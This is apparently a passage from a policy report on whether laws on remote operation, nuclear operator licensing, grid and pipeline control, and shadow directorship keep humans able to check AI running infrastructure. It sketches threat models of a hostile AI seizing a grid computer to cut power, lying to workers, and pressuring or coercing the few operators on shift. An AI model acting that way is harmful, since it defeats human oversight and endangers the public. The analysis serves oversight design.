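In 2023 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform in England and Wales, found that existing law did not expressly prohibit driving a car remotely. It advised the government to ban remote driving from abroad until there were suitable international agreements. Like the railway regulator, it was concerned about enforcement, because the British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country.

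In shipping, by contrast, a working group of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, agreed in 2023 that the master of an autonomous ship need not always be aboard. Under the principles it agreed for the IMO's planned code on autonomous ships, every such ship should still have a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene when necessary.

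The IMO's approach keeps a named master responsible for each ship but does not require the master to be aboard. It works best if the master has few other ships to look after. A master on shore could in principle take charge of several, and if three of them lost power in the same storm, the same person would be responsible for all three.

### What is a location rule for?

Supporters of location rules tend to give several reasons, and those reasons support different rules. If the problem is delay, the law should limit delay. Section 38754 allows a remote driver in Maine, across the continent from San Diego, but not one in Tijuana, a few miles away. A limit of, say, 200 milliseconds each way would address the danger directly and would also exclude bad connections inside the country. The Reason Foundation's preference for performance-based rules is most persuasive here.

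Transmission delay would be a poor reason for a location rule on a power grid. The remote operators at the second invented grid firm study each switching order before they approve it, so a half-second delay makes no practical difference. Automatic protection devices handle faults that need a response within a fraction of a second, wherever the operators sit.

Jurisdiction over the person is a much better reason. After a blackout, investigators may want to question the controller, test them for drugs or suspend their licence. If the controller is on another continent, the government can fine the firm but may need another country's help to do any of this. California's rules leave a similar gap even for operators at home, because they limit shifts for remote drivers of heavy trucks but not of cars.

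Jurisdiction can also protect remote operators, a point the debate over cars has mostly missed. A law that protects workers who refuse dangerous orders does little for an operator whose employer, contract and courts are all elsewhere. People who want human refusal to act as a check on AI should care about this protection at least as much as about punishment. Seventy assistants on duty are already few enough to replace or intimidate, and doing so would be even easier if they worked in a country where they could lose everything by refusing.

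Sabotage is harder to prevent when operators work in another country. A foreign government could order operators on its territory to open circuit breakers, or threaten their families until they did. Keeping operators in the home country makes that less likely and lets its government vet them. Markey's office adds that remote centres abroad may come under foreign rules on cybersecurity and data instead of American ones.

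However, a location rule doesn't make the network any safer, because a controller in the next town still sends orders over it and a hacker can attack it from anywhere. If lawmakers fear such an attack, including one by an AI, they need controls that work without the network. Some nuclear reactor designers also want remote operation, so the question won't be limited to cars and substations.

The last reason is that somebody may have to get to the machine. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. With 70 assistants on duty, that would be nearly 23 stops each, and it would hardly have mattered whether they were in the Philippines or the United States. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company's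 chief executive.

SB 1246 handles this problem better than it does the others. From July 2028 a company must immediately send a local incident technician when one of its cars is stuck and blocking traffic, or when emergency officials ask for one. The technician must have the "authority and ability to manually relocate or tow the vehicle". Companies must also have enough remote staff and communications capacity to respond at once, except when a wider telecommunications failure cuts the car off. The duty to send a technician has no such exception, so it still applies when a technician is needed most.

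The DMV's January draft took a similar approach. A company applying to test driverless cars would have to describe what happens when the link fails, including how many people respond, where they are and how fast they get there. This is a sensible location rule because it depends on how long a person takes to reach the car rather than which country they are in.

A grid law could copy it by letting controllers work from any office in the country, as long as the firm can get a qualified person to each major substation within, say, 45 minutes. That person would have to be able to work the switches by hand with the AI and the network both disconnected. One crew could cover many substations on an ordinary day, but a regional blackout would need many crews at once. The expensive part is that the law would have to require enough crews for such a blackout.

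The second invented firm would fail that test twice, because its controllers are abroad and it has nobody qualified nearby. The third firm has people at every substation, so they would arrive almost immediately. But unlike a tow truck driver, who only has to know how to move a car, someone switching a power line by hand has to know whether it is safe to do so, and with the network down they could not get that information through their earpiece.

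## What do the strictest operator licences require, and why are they being relaxed?

American nuclear power plants have some of the strictest operator rules in civilian industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor and each person who works the controls. Section 50.54 of its regulations sets out what staff the company must have, and Part 55 covers the operators' individual licences. But since 29 April 2026 a company building a new reactor has been able to use Part 53 instead, which allows licences with much lighter requirements at some plants and lets operators work away from the site. A proposed Part 57 would relax the rules further for very small reactors.

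### Who may work the controls?

The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* (section 50.54) makes these rules part of the reactor's licence, so a company that breaks them could lose permission to run the plant. Paragraph (i) forbids the company to let anyone but a licensed operator or senior operator work the controls.

Part 55, as reproduced in *Operators' Licenses* (2026) on eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, defines "controls" narrowly as equipment that directly changes the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which is roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die away. The mechanism that moves the control rods is a control, but a pump elsewhere in the plant may not be, even if it affects the power indirectly. Paragraph (j) lets people operate equipment with such indirect effects only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is at the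 controls.

Paragraph (k) requires a licensed person to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Paragraph (l) requires the people who direct the operators to hold senior licences. Paragraph (m) sets the minimum number of licensed people on site for each shift and requires a senior operator in the control room as well as the person at the controls.

Paragraph (i) limits who may work the controls, while paragraph (k) requires someone to be present at them. A company that automated every control could arguably comply with (i) without employing any operators, since nobody would be working the controls, but it would still violate (k).

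### Getting a licence and keeping it

An applicant for a Part 55 licence must pass a medical examination, a written exam and an operating test. The written exam draws on 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. The operating test includes a walk through the plant and usually a session on a simulator. Before applying, a trainee must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations on the reactor or a suitable simulator.

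The licence lasts six years. According to eCFR's *Licenses* (2026), the holder needs a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year and regular written exams. The standard retraining list contains 27 manoeuvres and faults, including starting the reactor, changing its power by hand and handling a failure of the automatic control system. The holder must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who works fewer must spend 40 hours working under another operator's direction before resuming normal duties.

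These rules exclude remote operators because paragraph (m) requires the minimum staff to be on site. Paragraph (k) alone might allow them, since a company could put a control panel in another city and seat the operator in front of it. If the grid had a rule like (m), the second invented firm would have to bring its controllers back from another continent.

The third firm's workers, with their six weeks of training, would fail the written exam. The firm also couldn't name its AI as the workers' director, because section 50.54(l) reserves that role for individuals with senior licences. Neither section 50.54 nor Part 55 expressly covers a fully licensed operator who does whatever an AI recommends.

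Rubber-stamp approval is harder to exclude, because paragraph (j) requires consent but sets no minimum time for considering a request. The first firm's controller could pass every exam, sit at the controls and still press "Issue" every 48 seconds. The annual operating test would help, because it resembles the planted errors that a grid law could use. But people know they are being examined during the test, and they may do much less on an ordinary night shift.

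The licence also gives limited security to an operator who refuses an order, because it ends when the job ends or when the company decides that the person no longer needs it. A separate federal law protects nuclear workers who refuse to take part in a breach of nuclear safety law, but it would help much less if an operator refused a lawful instruction because they distrusted the AI behind it.

### The plants that don't need anyone in an accident

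Part 53 instead starts from whether the plant needs human help when something goes wrong. The rule was published on 30 March 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the American nuclear industry's trade body, and took effect a month later.

eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026) divides new plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can get through an accident without human action. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". The NRC decides each plant's class when it approves the operating licence.

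To qualify as self-reliant, a plant must keep radiation doses within the legal limits during the accidents it is designed to withstand, without relying on human action. Its layers of backup protection must not rely on any important human action either. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested limiting this test to 72 hours. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) refused, because a plant must reach its planned end state without human help, however long that takes.

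Another commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to one criterion's list of features that can take the place of human action. The NRC refused that too, because it wanted very robust mechanisms, such as the physical characteristics of the design. But elsewhere in the same document, the NRC lets applicants decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. Software can therefore help applicants meet the criteria, though how much won't be clear until the first applications.

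Plants that depend on people still need individually licensed operators, but self-reliant plants use "generally licensed reactor operators". The regulation itself grants a general licence to everybody who meets its conditions, so a person gets one by completing the company's training, passing its exam and taking the job. The NRC approves the training and examination programmes but does not have to approve each exam in advance. The company sends the NRC a list of names once a year and doesn't have to report when somebody leaves.

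| | Section 50.54 and Part 55 | Part 53, plant depends on people | Part 53, self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, six years | Individual, six years | General, with no application or renewal |
| Medical requirement | Yes | Yes | None |
| Staff on shift | Minimum set by regulation | Plan approved by the NRC | Plan approved by the NRC, with enough operators to monitor continually |
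| Operator's location | At the controls, on site | No general rule | No general rule |
| Automatic response to outside demand for power | Not allowed | Allowed with a check | Allowed with a check |

Generally licensed operators must still follow drug and alcohol rules and be trained in the tasks they carry out. The NRC can suspend any of these operators. They are still qualified, but the company now does most of the checking.

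### Operators away from the plant

Part 53 has no equivalent of the old requirement that an operator be at the controls. One commenter pointed out that operators at a plant that depends on people could therefore work off site, and that the draft did not guarantee they could shut the reactor down from there. The NRC agreed and changed the rule. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), every plant must now enable its licensed operators to start an immediate shutdown "from their location".

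This is probably the most useful clause in Part 53 for anyone who wants people to be able to stop an AI. But an off-site shutdown button works only if its link to the plant does. The clause doesn't require the signal to bypass the network or the software that runs the reactor, although the NRC could raise this when it reviews a design.

An operator may also hold a licence covering several plants that belong to the same company, and the NRC confirmed that the plants need not be in the same place. Under eCFR's *General exemptions* (2026), an unlicensed trainee must still have a licensed operator present to work the controls, even though that operator could otherwise do the same job remotely.

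Engineering help can also be remote. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC introduced shift technical advisors to help crews recognise and diagnose problems. Part 53 still requires access to somebody with an engineering or physical science degree or a professional engineer's licence, but that person can be off site and answer a call. The NRC also rejected a commenter's request for one manager on every shift with authority over all the plant's operations, calling it overly restrictive.

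### Three ways to refuse a demand for power

Part 53 most clearly replaces people with machines in its rule on load following. Load following means that a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions or signals, typically because the grid needs more or less electricity. Section 50.54 does not currently allow this, according to *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates. An operator can change the output by hand to meet the grid's needs, which doesn't count as load following.

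Section 53.740(f), in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), allows load following if at least one of the following is "immediately capable of refusing demands": an automatic protection system that acts earlier than the plant's normal protection would, an automated control system, or a licensed operator.

Suppose a grid company's computer instructs a reactor to go from 200 to 290 megawatts within ten minutes while one of the reactor's pumps is out for repair. An operator or the plant's control software could detect that the pump is out and refuse the instruction. Or a protection system could intervene as the reactor approached a limit, perhaps at 105% of full power instead of the normal system's 110%. The company needs only one of these three safeguards, so it can leave the operator out of the decision.

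A plant may let software decide which demands to refuse, whether or not it depends on human action in an accident.

The human role has shrunk in stages. Under the old paragraph (j), nobody could operate equipment that might affect the reactor's power without a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. Section 53.740(e) requires only that a licensed operator be monitoring the plant at the time. During load following, paragraph (f) removes even that requirement, so nobody has to watch the demands as they arrive. Self-reliant plants must still have enough staff to monitor their reactors continually, and every plant must have the shutdown function.

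The permitted grounds for refusal matter at least as much. The check must be able to refuse a demand that could threaten the plant's safe operation or that the plant's equipment can't meet, but it doesn't have to cover the demand's effects on anyone else.

If a hostile AI took control of the grid company's computer on a very cold evening and told 20 reactors to halve their output at once, a city would lose power. Every reactor is safe at half power, so the automated checks, working as designed, would all accept the demand. A human operator might find the demand strange and call someone to ask about it, but section 53.740(f) doesn't require that call, or require the operator to be there to make it.

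The NRC's replies leave a similar gap for people without licences. A commenter proposed that unlicensed staff could command a reactor's "states" or "modes" and the plant would work out how to reach them. The NRC thought this might be allowed if those staff didn't manipulate anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that could affect reactivity. This is close to California's treatment of the remote assistant who gives a car new goals but doesn't steer it. The NRC was discussing people, but if choosing a mode is not manipulating a control, the limit on who may manipulate controls would not stop an AI from choosing one.

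### Why the NRC thinks this is reasonable

The NRC reasons that operators at a self-reliant plant have no part in keeping the public safe in an accident, so strict requirements for them add cost and very little safety. For example, checking an operator's heart every two years doesn't protect people nearby if the reactor would cool itself even with the operator unconscious.

One commenter objected to the new class of operators and wanted them to have licences and medical standards similar to those of other operators. The NRC replied that other operators need stricter medical rules because they carry out safety functions, which the new class does not. That reasoning seems sound if radiation is the only danger considered.

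There is also a good safety argument for reactors that depend less on people. Operators get tired and misread instruments, so a reactor that can withstand an absent or confused operator is better than one that needs a highly skilled, alert operator at all hours. The NRC told a critic that the important question is whether a plant relies on its operator for safety, and that the plant's level of autonomy doesn't settle it. If companies can save money by building plants that stay safe without an operator's intervention, they have a reason to build them.

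The lighter licences save fairly little money. In its analysis of the proposed rule, the NRC estimated the saving at about $2 million per facility, which is small compared with the cost of a reactor. Employing fewer staff would save far more, and companies can propose that separately in their staffing plans.

The change also had political causes. A 2019 law required the NRC to write rules that would fit many kinds of reactor, and a 2025 executive order directed it to speed up licensing. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, described the change as "removing the friction in legacy frameworks that are no longer needed today", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The older rules may change too. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a later proposal to overhaul the agency's licensing and oversight regulations.

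But the NRC did not give the industry everything it asked for. It kept the annual list of operators' names and rejected a suggestion that companies certify their own operators. It said the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, so it had no power to hand that job to them.

That law therefore keeps some kind of licence in place even where the NRC sees little safety value in the operator. However, the Act defines an operator as an individual who manipulates the controls. Requiring a licence for anyone who does that is different from requiring that somebody do it, the same distinction as between paragraphs (i) and (k).

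### One operator for a fleet of reactors

Microreactors are small enough to build in a factory and deliver by lorry, and their makers hope to sell many. Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that Part 53 still treats each plant as a separate project, which suits larger reactors better. The NRC formally proposed Part 57 on 1 May 2026 to address this.

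The NRC's summary *Proposed Part 57* lists provisions for remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation. The rule would adjust staffing and qualifications to reflect the smaller role operators may have. Companies could propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes if safety doesn't depend on operator action. The NRC would make targeted inspections instead of keeping an inspector at each site. A single permit could cover many sites, including some in towns and cities.

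Applicants could also adapt the regulation's definitions if a safety analysis of their design justified it. If they could adapt the definition of "controls", they could help decide which actions need a licensed person.

Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet of reactors. It says the lighter rules are based on analysing the worst possible accident instead of a long list of likelier ones. If even that accident would do little harm, the case for having an operator beside each reactor is weak.

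Part 57, which would help carry out the 2025 executive order, was still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under that order.

Letting one operator oversee many reactors could greatly reduce staffing. Suppose a company runs 100 microreactors of 5 megawatts each, together enough to power about 400,000 American homes. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness. The company would need 500 operators to staff every reactor separately, but only five if one person at a time could oversee the whole fleet.

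Those five may be plenty for accident safety, but they are very few as a check on an AI, because anyone who wanted to misuse the fleet would have to deceive, bribe or threaten only whoever was on shift. Cotra's worry about a small group of coerced or willing helpers applies fairly strongly here. The worst-case analysis would miss this risk because it covers the radiation each reactor might release, not the effects of all 100 switching off together.

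### When the reason for the operator disappears

The old nuclear rules come closest to what some writers on AI risk want, because under them a plant may not lawfully run without a trained person present. But the NRC wrote the rules to prevent accidents, not to keep machines dependent on people, so the reason for requiring a person disappears when a design no longer needs one to prevent accidents.

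A reactor that needs no human help in an accident is also the easiest kind for an AI to run without human cooperation. If people are there as a check on AI, they are therefore most valuable at the plants where Part 53 requires the least of them.

The same thing could happen to a grid law. Suppose a legislature copies section 50.54, requires a licensed controller for every switching order and states that the purpose is to prevent blackouts. Ten years later, a firm shows that its AI causes fewer blackouts working alone than when controllers approve its orders. The firm asks for an exemption, and the law's stated purpose justifies granting it. A regulator who suspected that the controllers were useful for some other reason would have no basis in the law for refusing.

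The Atomic Energy Act also charges the NRC with protecting the country's "common defense and security", which might cover concerns about a hostile AI. But the NRC justified the lighter operator licences by the operators' small role in safety. It would need a different argument for keeping people at a plant that was safe without them, and that argument would have to justify giving up a definite saving in wages.

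The change can also be exaggerated. Part 53 still requires self-reliant plants to have licensed operators who monitor the reactor continually and can shut it down. They may be a better check than a larger crew with no shutdown function. Even an autonomous reactor needs people to repair its pumps and turbines. Part 53 calls workers who operate components other than the controls "auxiliary operators" and doesn't require them to have a licence. An AI running a plant might therefore depend on these workers for longer than on the licensed operators, although Part 53 checks their qualifications less.

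### Grid and pipeline controllers

Other American infrastructure has been run remotely for years under lighter rules. Controllers at distant regional centres run the high-voltage grid, for example. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), through its standard PER-003, requires grid companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Candidates take an exam, then complete further training every three years to keep the certificate. Someone without one may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position.

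PER-003 does not require the operator to be near the equipment or to have a medical examination. It is fairly strict about who may fill a position, but it arguably doesn't require a company to keep a position whose tasks software has taken over. PER-003 is closer to paragraph (i) of section 50.54 than to paragraph (k).

Federal pipeline rules (49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for oil and other hazardous liquids) define a controller as a qualified person who monitors and controls a pipeline remotely from a control room. The federal government does not license individual controllers, so the company decides whether its controllers are qualified.

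The pipeline rules, though, are more useful than the nuclear clauses on workload. A pipeline company must limit controllers' hours and give them enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. It must also check at least once a year that each controller has enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. A grid firm under a similar duty would have to explain why 48 seconds is enough for a switching order. Pipeline companies must also specify who else can direct a controller or override their technical decisions, which would be a natural place to ask whether an AI has that authority.

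Both rules, however, apply to companies that have a controller working in a control room. A company that automated everything and dismissed its last controller would apparently no longer have to follow them, though other pipeline safety rules would still apply.

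## Is a person who only follows an AI's instructions the operator?

The workers at the third invented grid firm were easy to rule out as operators because they had only six weeks of training. Suppose the firm replaces them with experienced controllers who hold certificates, live near the substations and understand the whole network. The firm keeps the cameras and earpieces, and the AI still works out which switch to open and when. The controllers turn the handles it names.

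The firm now satisfies nearly every rule on who may operate and where. Its operators are licensed, on site and at the controls, and they might well catch most planted errors because they can recognize dangerous orders. They also do real work, unlike a controller who signs off by pressing "Issue" every 48 seconds, but none of them decides what the grid should do.

These controllers are operators if the law's purpose is to ensure that no switch moves unless a person moves it, but not if its purpose is to have people run the grid. Very little in existing law would distinguish a person who runs the grid from one who only moves the switches.

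### Why firms may want AI-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this kind of work to become common. Their essay *The Industrial Explosion*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three stages through which AI could make the physical economy grow extremely fast. The first is AI-directed human labour, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and then nanotechnology.

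AI-directed human labour comes first because it doesn't require better robots. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch them and give each one specific advice in real time. Many people would move into manual work because AI had made their thinking economically useless.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that individual workers become about twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and people leaving office jobs double the manual workforce. Together these multiply output by twelve, which they round to ten. The factor of three comes from comparing top firms with average ones, but some of that gap must come from better equipment, which instructions through an earpiece can't provide. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this, and call their essay a rough research note.

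Even if AI direction only doubled output, a utility would have a strong reason to adopt it. A law requiring people to physically work the controls wouldn't prevent this, since the utility would need people to do that anyway. Gains of this size would depend on the workers nearly always following what the essay calls "advice".

### What AI managers decided in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs, a startup that tests whether AI can run businesses, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. The attendants greet customers and restock shelves (Axios, 2026, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*). Andon Labs is their legal employer.

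In August the company announced that Luna had fired an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna's part seems to have been much smaller than the announcement suggested. Luna had written a policy on lateness and then lost track of it. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

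Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports Andon Labs' position that human managers step in only if the AI does something illegal or unethical. That is hard to reconcile with the prompting Luna received. Uber and Cigna had reasons to play up the human part in their decisions, but a startup known for AI-run shops has reason to play it down. To its credit, Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had "needed a nudge", a phrase that Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) quotes. One of the shop's workers told Pirate Wires that the AI boss was "a damn near non-entity".

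Luna probably decides more of the everyday business. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, the AI makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and takes strategic doubts to "the Board". However, an AI's account of its own independence is weak evidence. The forgetfulness may not last, because KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a screen in the shop in December with the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

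Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an AI called Mona handles hiring and stock while people make the coffee. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The staff could challenge Mona because they knew how eggs are cooked and could see the kitchen, unlike a worker told to turn a handle who neither knows what it does nor sees its effects.

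Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*), so having staff work under an AI apparently did not in itself prevent it from passing.

Some AI agents hire people for single tasks through the website RentAHuman. The tasks include checking that a shop's address exists and holding up a sign for a photo. More than 776,000 people had signed up by July 2026, by the platform's own count, according to Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The number of sign-ups is weak evidence of how much work is available, since the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

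Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that supplies were low and paid a person to deliver beer. The agent seems to have made that decision itself, but somebody had already given it the job. Jurist notes that the agents usually work for a company or developer. In all these cases there is a human or a firm for the law to hold responsible, and the stakes are low.

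### Shadow directors

Courts have long dealt with people who hold a position while someone else makes their decisions. Company directors owe legal duties to the company, so a person who wants control without the duties may fill the board with obedient people. Under section 251 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, that person is a shadow director if the directors are "accustomed to act" on their directions or instructions. Many of a director's duties then apply to the shadow director too.

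The test depends on a pattern of behaviour, so a single instruction is rarely enough. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, the Court of Appeal held that two men who had advised a failed travel company without sitting on its board were shadow directors. The court looked for real influence over the company's affairs. It held that advice could count as a direction, and that the board need not have given up its own judgement entirely.

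This fits the invented firm rather well. Its controllers are accustomed to act on the AI's instructions, even if the firm calls those instructions "recommendations", and the log would be evidence of this pattern.

But section 251 applies to a "person", which in English law means a human or a body such as a company. The consequences of being a shadow director also require a person, because a court can't ban software from running companies or make it repay creditors. The court could look for a person behind the AI, such as the firm that sold it, but might find nobody who wanted the AI's particular orders or knew about them. Legal scholars have discussed AI in the boardroom, but no British court appears to have treated an AI as a shadow director.

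The doctrine has another drawback for anyone drafting a grid law. It makes the hidden director responsible, but the board members remain directors even if they only follow instructions. By analogy, the worker with the earpiece would still be the operator.

### Acting under dictation

Administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, goes further. If a statute gives an official a choice, the official has to make it and may not simply obey someone else. A court can cancel a decision made under dictation.

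In *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on good farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court cancelled the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The housing minister could ask for a colleague's view and give it great weight, but he could not treat it as final.

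This test is closer to what a grid law needs, because a dictated decision is invalid. It also depends mainly on what the official did, so it might work even if the instructions came from a machine. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge on whether judicial review can cope with AI, lists the bans on fettering and delegating discretion among the principles that courts apply. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) addresses automation bias in partly automated government decisions. Both may influence judges, but neither is a ruling that an official acted under an AI's dictation.

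The rule protects a choice that a statute gave to somebody. A utility's employee usually has no such choice, since employment mostly consists of following the employer's instructions. A grid law would therefore have to give the controller the decision before it could forbid anyone to dictate it. Court review would also come too late, because a court can reopen a decision about a gravel pit months afterwards but can't undo a blackout.

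Sometimes the person who gives the orders also has to pay damages. In *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959), the premier of Quebec had a restaurant owner's liquor licence cancelled because the owner had posted bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered the premier to pay damages personally. If the orders come from an AI, there may be no person who gave them to hold liable.

### The letter that nobody read

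An Australian case raises the more basic question of whether an official who never thought about a matter has decided anything. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, which the officer hadn't read, stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest.

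Pintarich paid on time. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty* reports that a bank had lent him the money on the basis of the letter. The tax office later waived only a small part of the interest, and Pintarich argued that it had already decided to waive the rest.

Two of the three appeal judges ruled against the taxpayer in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). All three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the whole debt, but nobody had reached that conclusion.

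The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought a person could make a decision without consciously engaging with it, or make one that differed from what they intended. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision had to account for machines that decide without human mental input. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

The case did not involve AI, but Daly connects it to automated decisions in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*. If a statute calls for a "decision", somebody might argue that one made by a machine does not count. Daly adds that a statute authorising automation would undercut this argument. Australia already has such statutes. Its Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

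The majority's test would be a poor way to identify AI-directed workers, because a controller who hears an order, decides to obey and turns the handle has gone through a mental process, even if it took two seconds. The test can also reward carelessness, as it did when it favoured the agency that sent an unread letter over the man who relied on it. A utility might similarly argue after a blackout that nobody had decided to cut the power. A grid law that borrowed the test would have to stop firms from using it as a defence.

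### Grid staff already follow software

The main objection to disqualifying AI-directed workers as operators is that the same rule might disqualify almost everyone who runs a modern grid. In the large American power markets, software calculates about every five minutes how much each power station should produce, and staff follow these targets, called set-points. In an emergency, a reactor crew follows written procedures step by step, and most people would prefer that to improvising.

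This objection shows that obedience alone can't be the test. But people wrote the reactor procedures in advance, and the crew can read ahead to see where each step leads. Federal rules also let a crew depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and a senior operator approves.

The power station's set-points are a harder comparison, because nobody there could redo the software's calculation in five minutes. But people chose the software's goal, roughly the cheapest supply that doesn't overload the network, and can check afterwards whether it was met. The AI in the earpiece may also choose the goals, and the worker hears only the next step.

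American grid standards distinguish commands from advice. NERC, which writes them, defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of part of the grid. A discussion of options doesn't count. Power station staff must obey a grid controller's Operating Instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. An AI is arguably not "operating personnel", so staff would not have the same duty to obey its order. But if a human controller reads the AI's order to them over the telephone, it probably becomes a valid Operating Instruction.

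NERC's rules also require the person receiving a spoken instruction to repeat it back. The third firm's workers do something similar when they read each order aloud. Reading it aloud shows they heard the order, but not that they understood it.

### Where could the law draw the line?

A law could base the answer on who sets the goal, whether the worker is given reasons for the instructions, whether they can refuse without penalty, and how much of their work is following them. The table applies these tests to real jobs and to the invented firm's new controllers.

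| | Who sets the goal? | Reasons | Refusal | How often? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station staff following set-points | People who write the market's rules | Known in general, but hard to check each time | Allowed on limited grounds | Routinely |
| Reactor crew in an emergency | People who wrote the procedures | Studied in training | Departures allowed with approval | Mostly in emergencies |
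| Stockholm baristas | The AI, within Andon Labs' brief | Often obvious from the kitchen | They objected to the eggs | For stock and management, not each coffee |
| Third firm's new controllers | The AI | None given | Possible, at an unknown cost | Every order |

One intuitive test is who sets the goal. If a controller decides that a power line must be switched off by two o'clock so that a crew can repair it, and the AI works out which switches to open, the AI is supporting the controller's decision. If the AI decides that the line needs repair and tells the controller which switches to open, the AI is directing the work. Responsible charge, the engineers' rule about directing work from the beginning, rests on a similar idea. The goal has to be specific enough for someone to judge whether a particular order serves it. Otherwise, a firm could claim that its chief executive set the goal years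 ago by telling the AI to keep the lights on cheaply.

It is easy to require an AI to give reasons for its instructions. The AI could tell the worker which homes will lose power, for how long and why. But a hostile AI could lie, and a capable one would do it convincingly, so the worker would need some way to check the explanation, such as a network display that the AI can't alter.

Refusal has to be safe for the worker as well as physically possible. An AI that draws up rotas and recommends dismissals can penalise a worker who keeps refusing, perhaps by offering fewer shifts. Andon Labs guarantees its shop workers' pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but Lichtenberg reports that its promise ended with the words "For now." A grid law could bar the system that gives the orders from influencing the pay, shifts or dismissal of the people who receive them. Refusing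 would still carry risks, because a controller who wrongly refuses an order might leave a hospital without power.

Pressure doesn't always amount to direction. In *Buzzle Operations v Apple Computer Australia* (2011), an Australian appeal court held that Apple was not a shadow director of a company that resold its computers, even though Apple was a major supplier and creditor and had insisted on certain terms. The reseller's directors could still judge whether accepting those terms was in their company's interest, whereas a worker who gets no reasons for an instruction can't make that kind of judgement.

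Frequency is the easiest of these tests to measure, and it resembles the "accustomed to act" test for shadow directors. A regulator could count what share of a controller's actions the AI initiated. But a firm could easily manipulate that figure by letting its controllers choose when to test the alarms and counting each test as a human decision, while the AI chose every switching order. The count should therefore cover only actions with serious consequences. Even then, a high share would justify an investigation but would not prove that the worker decides nothing.

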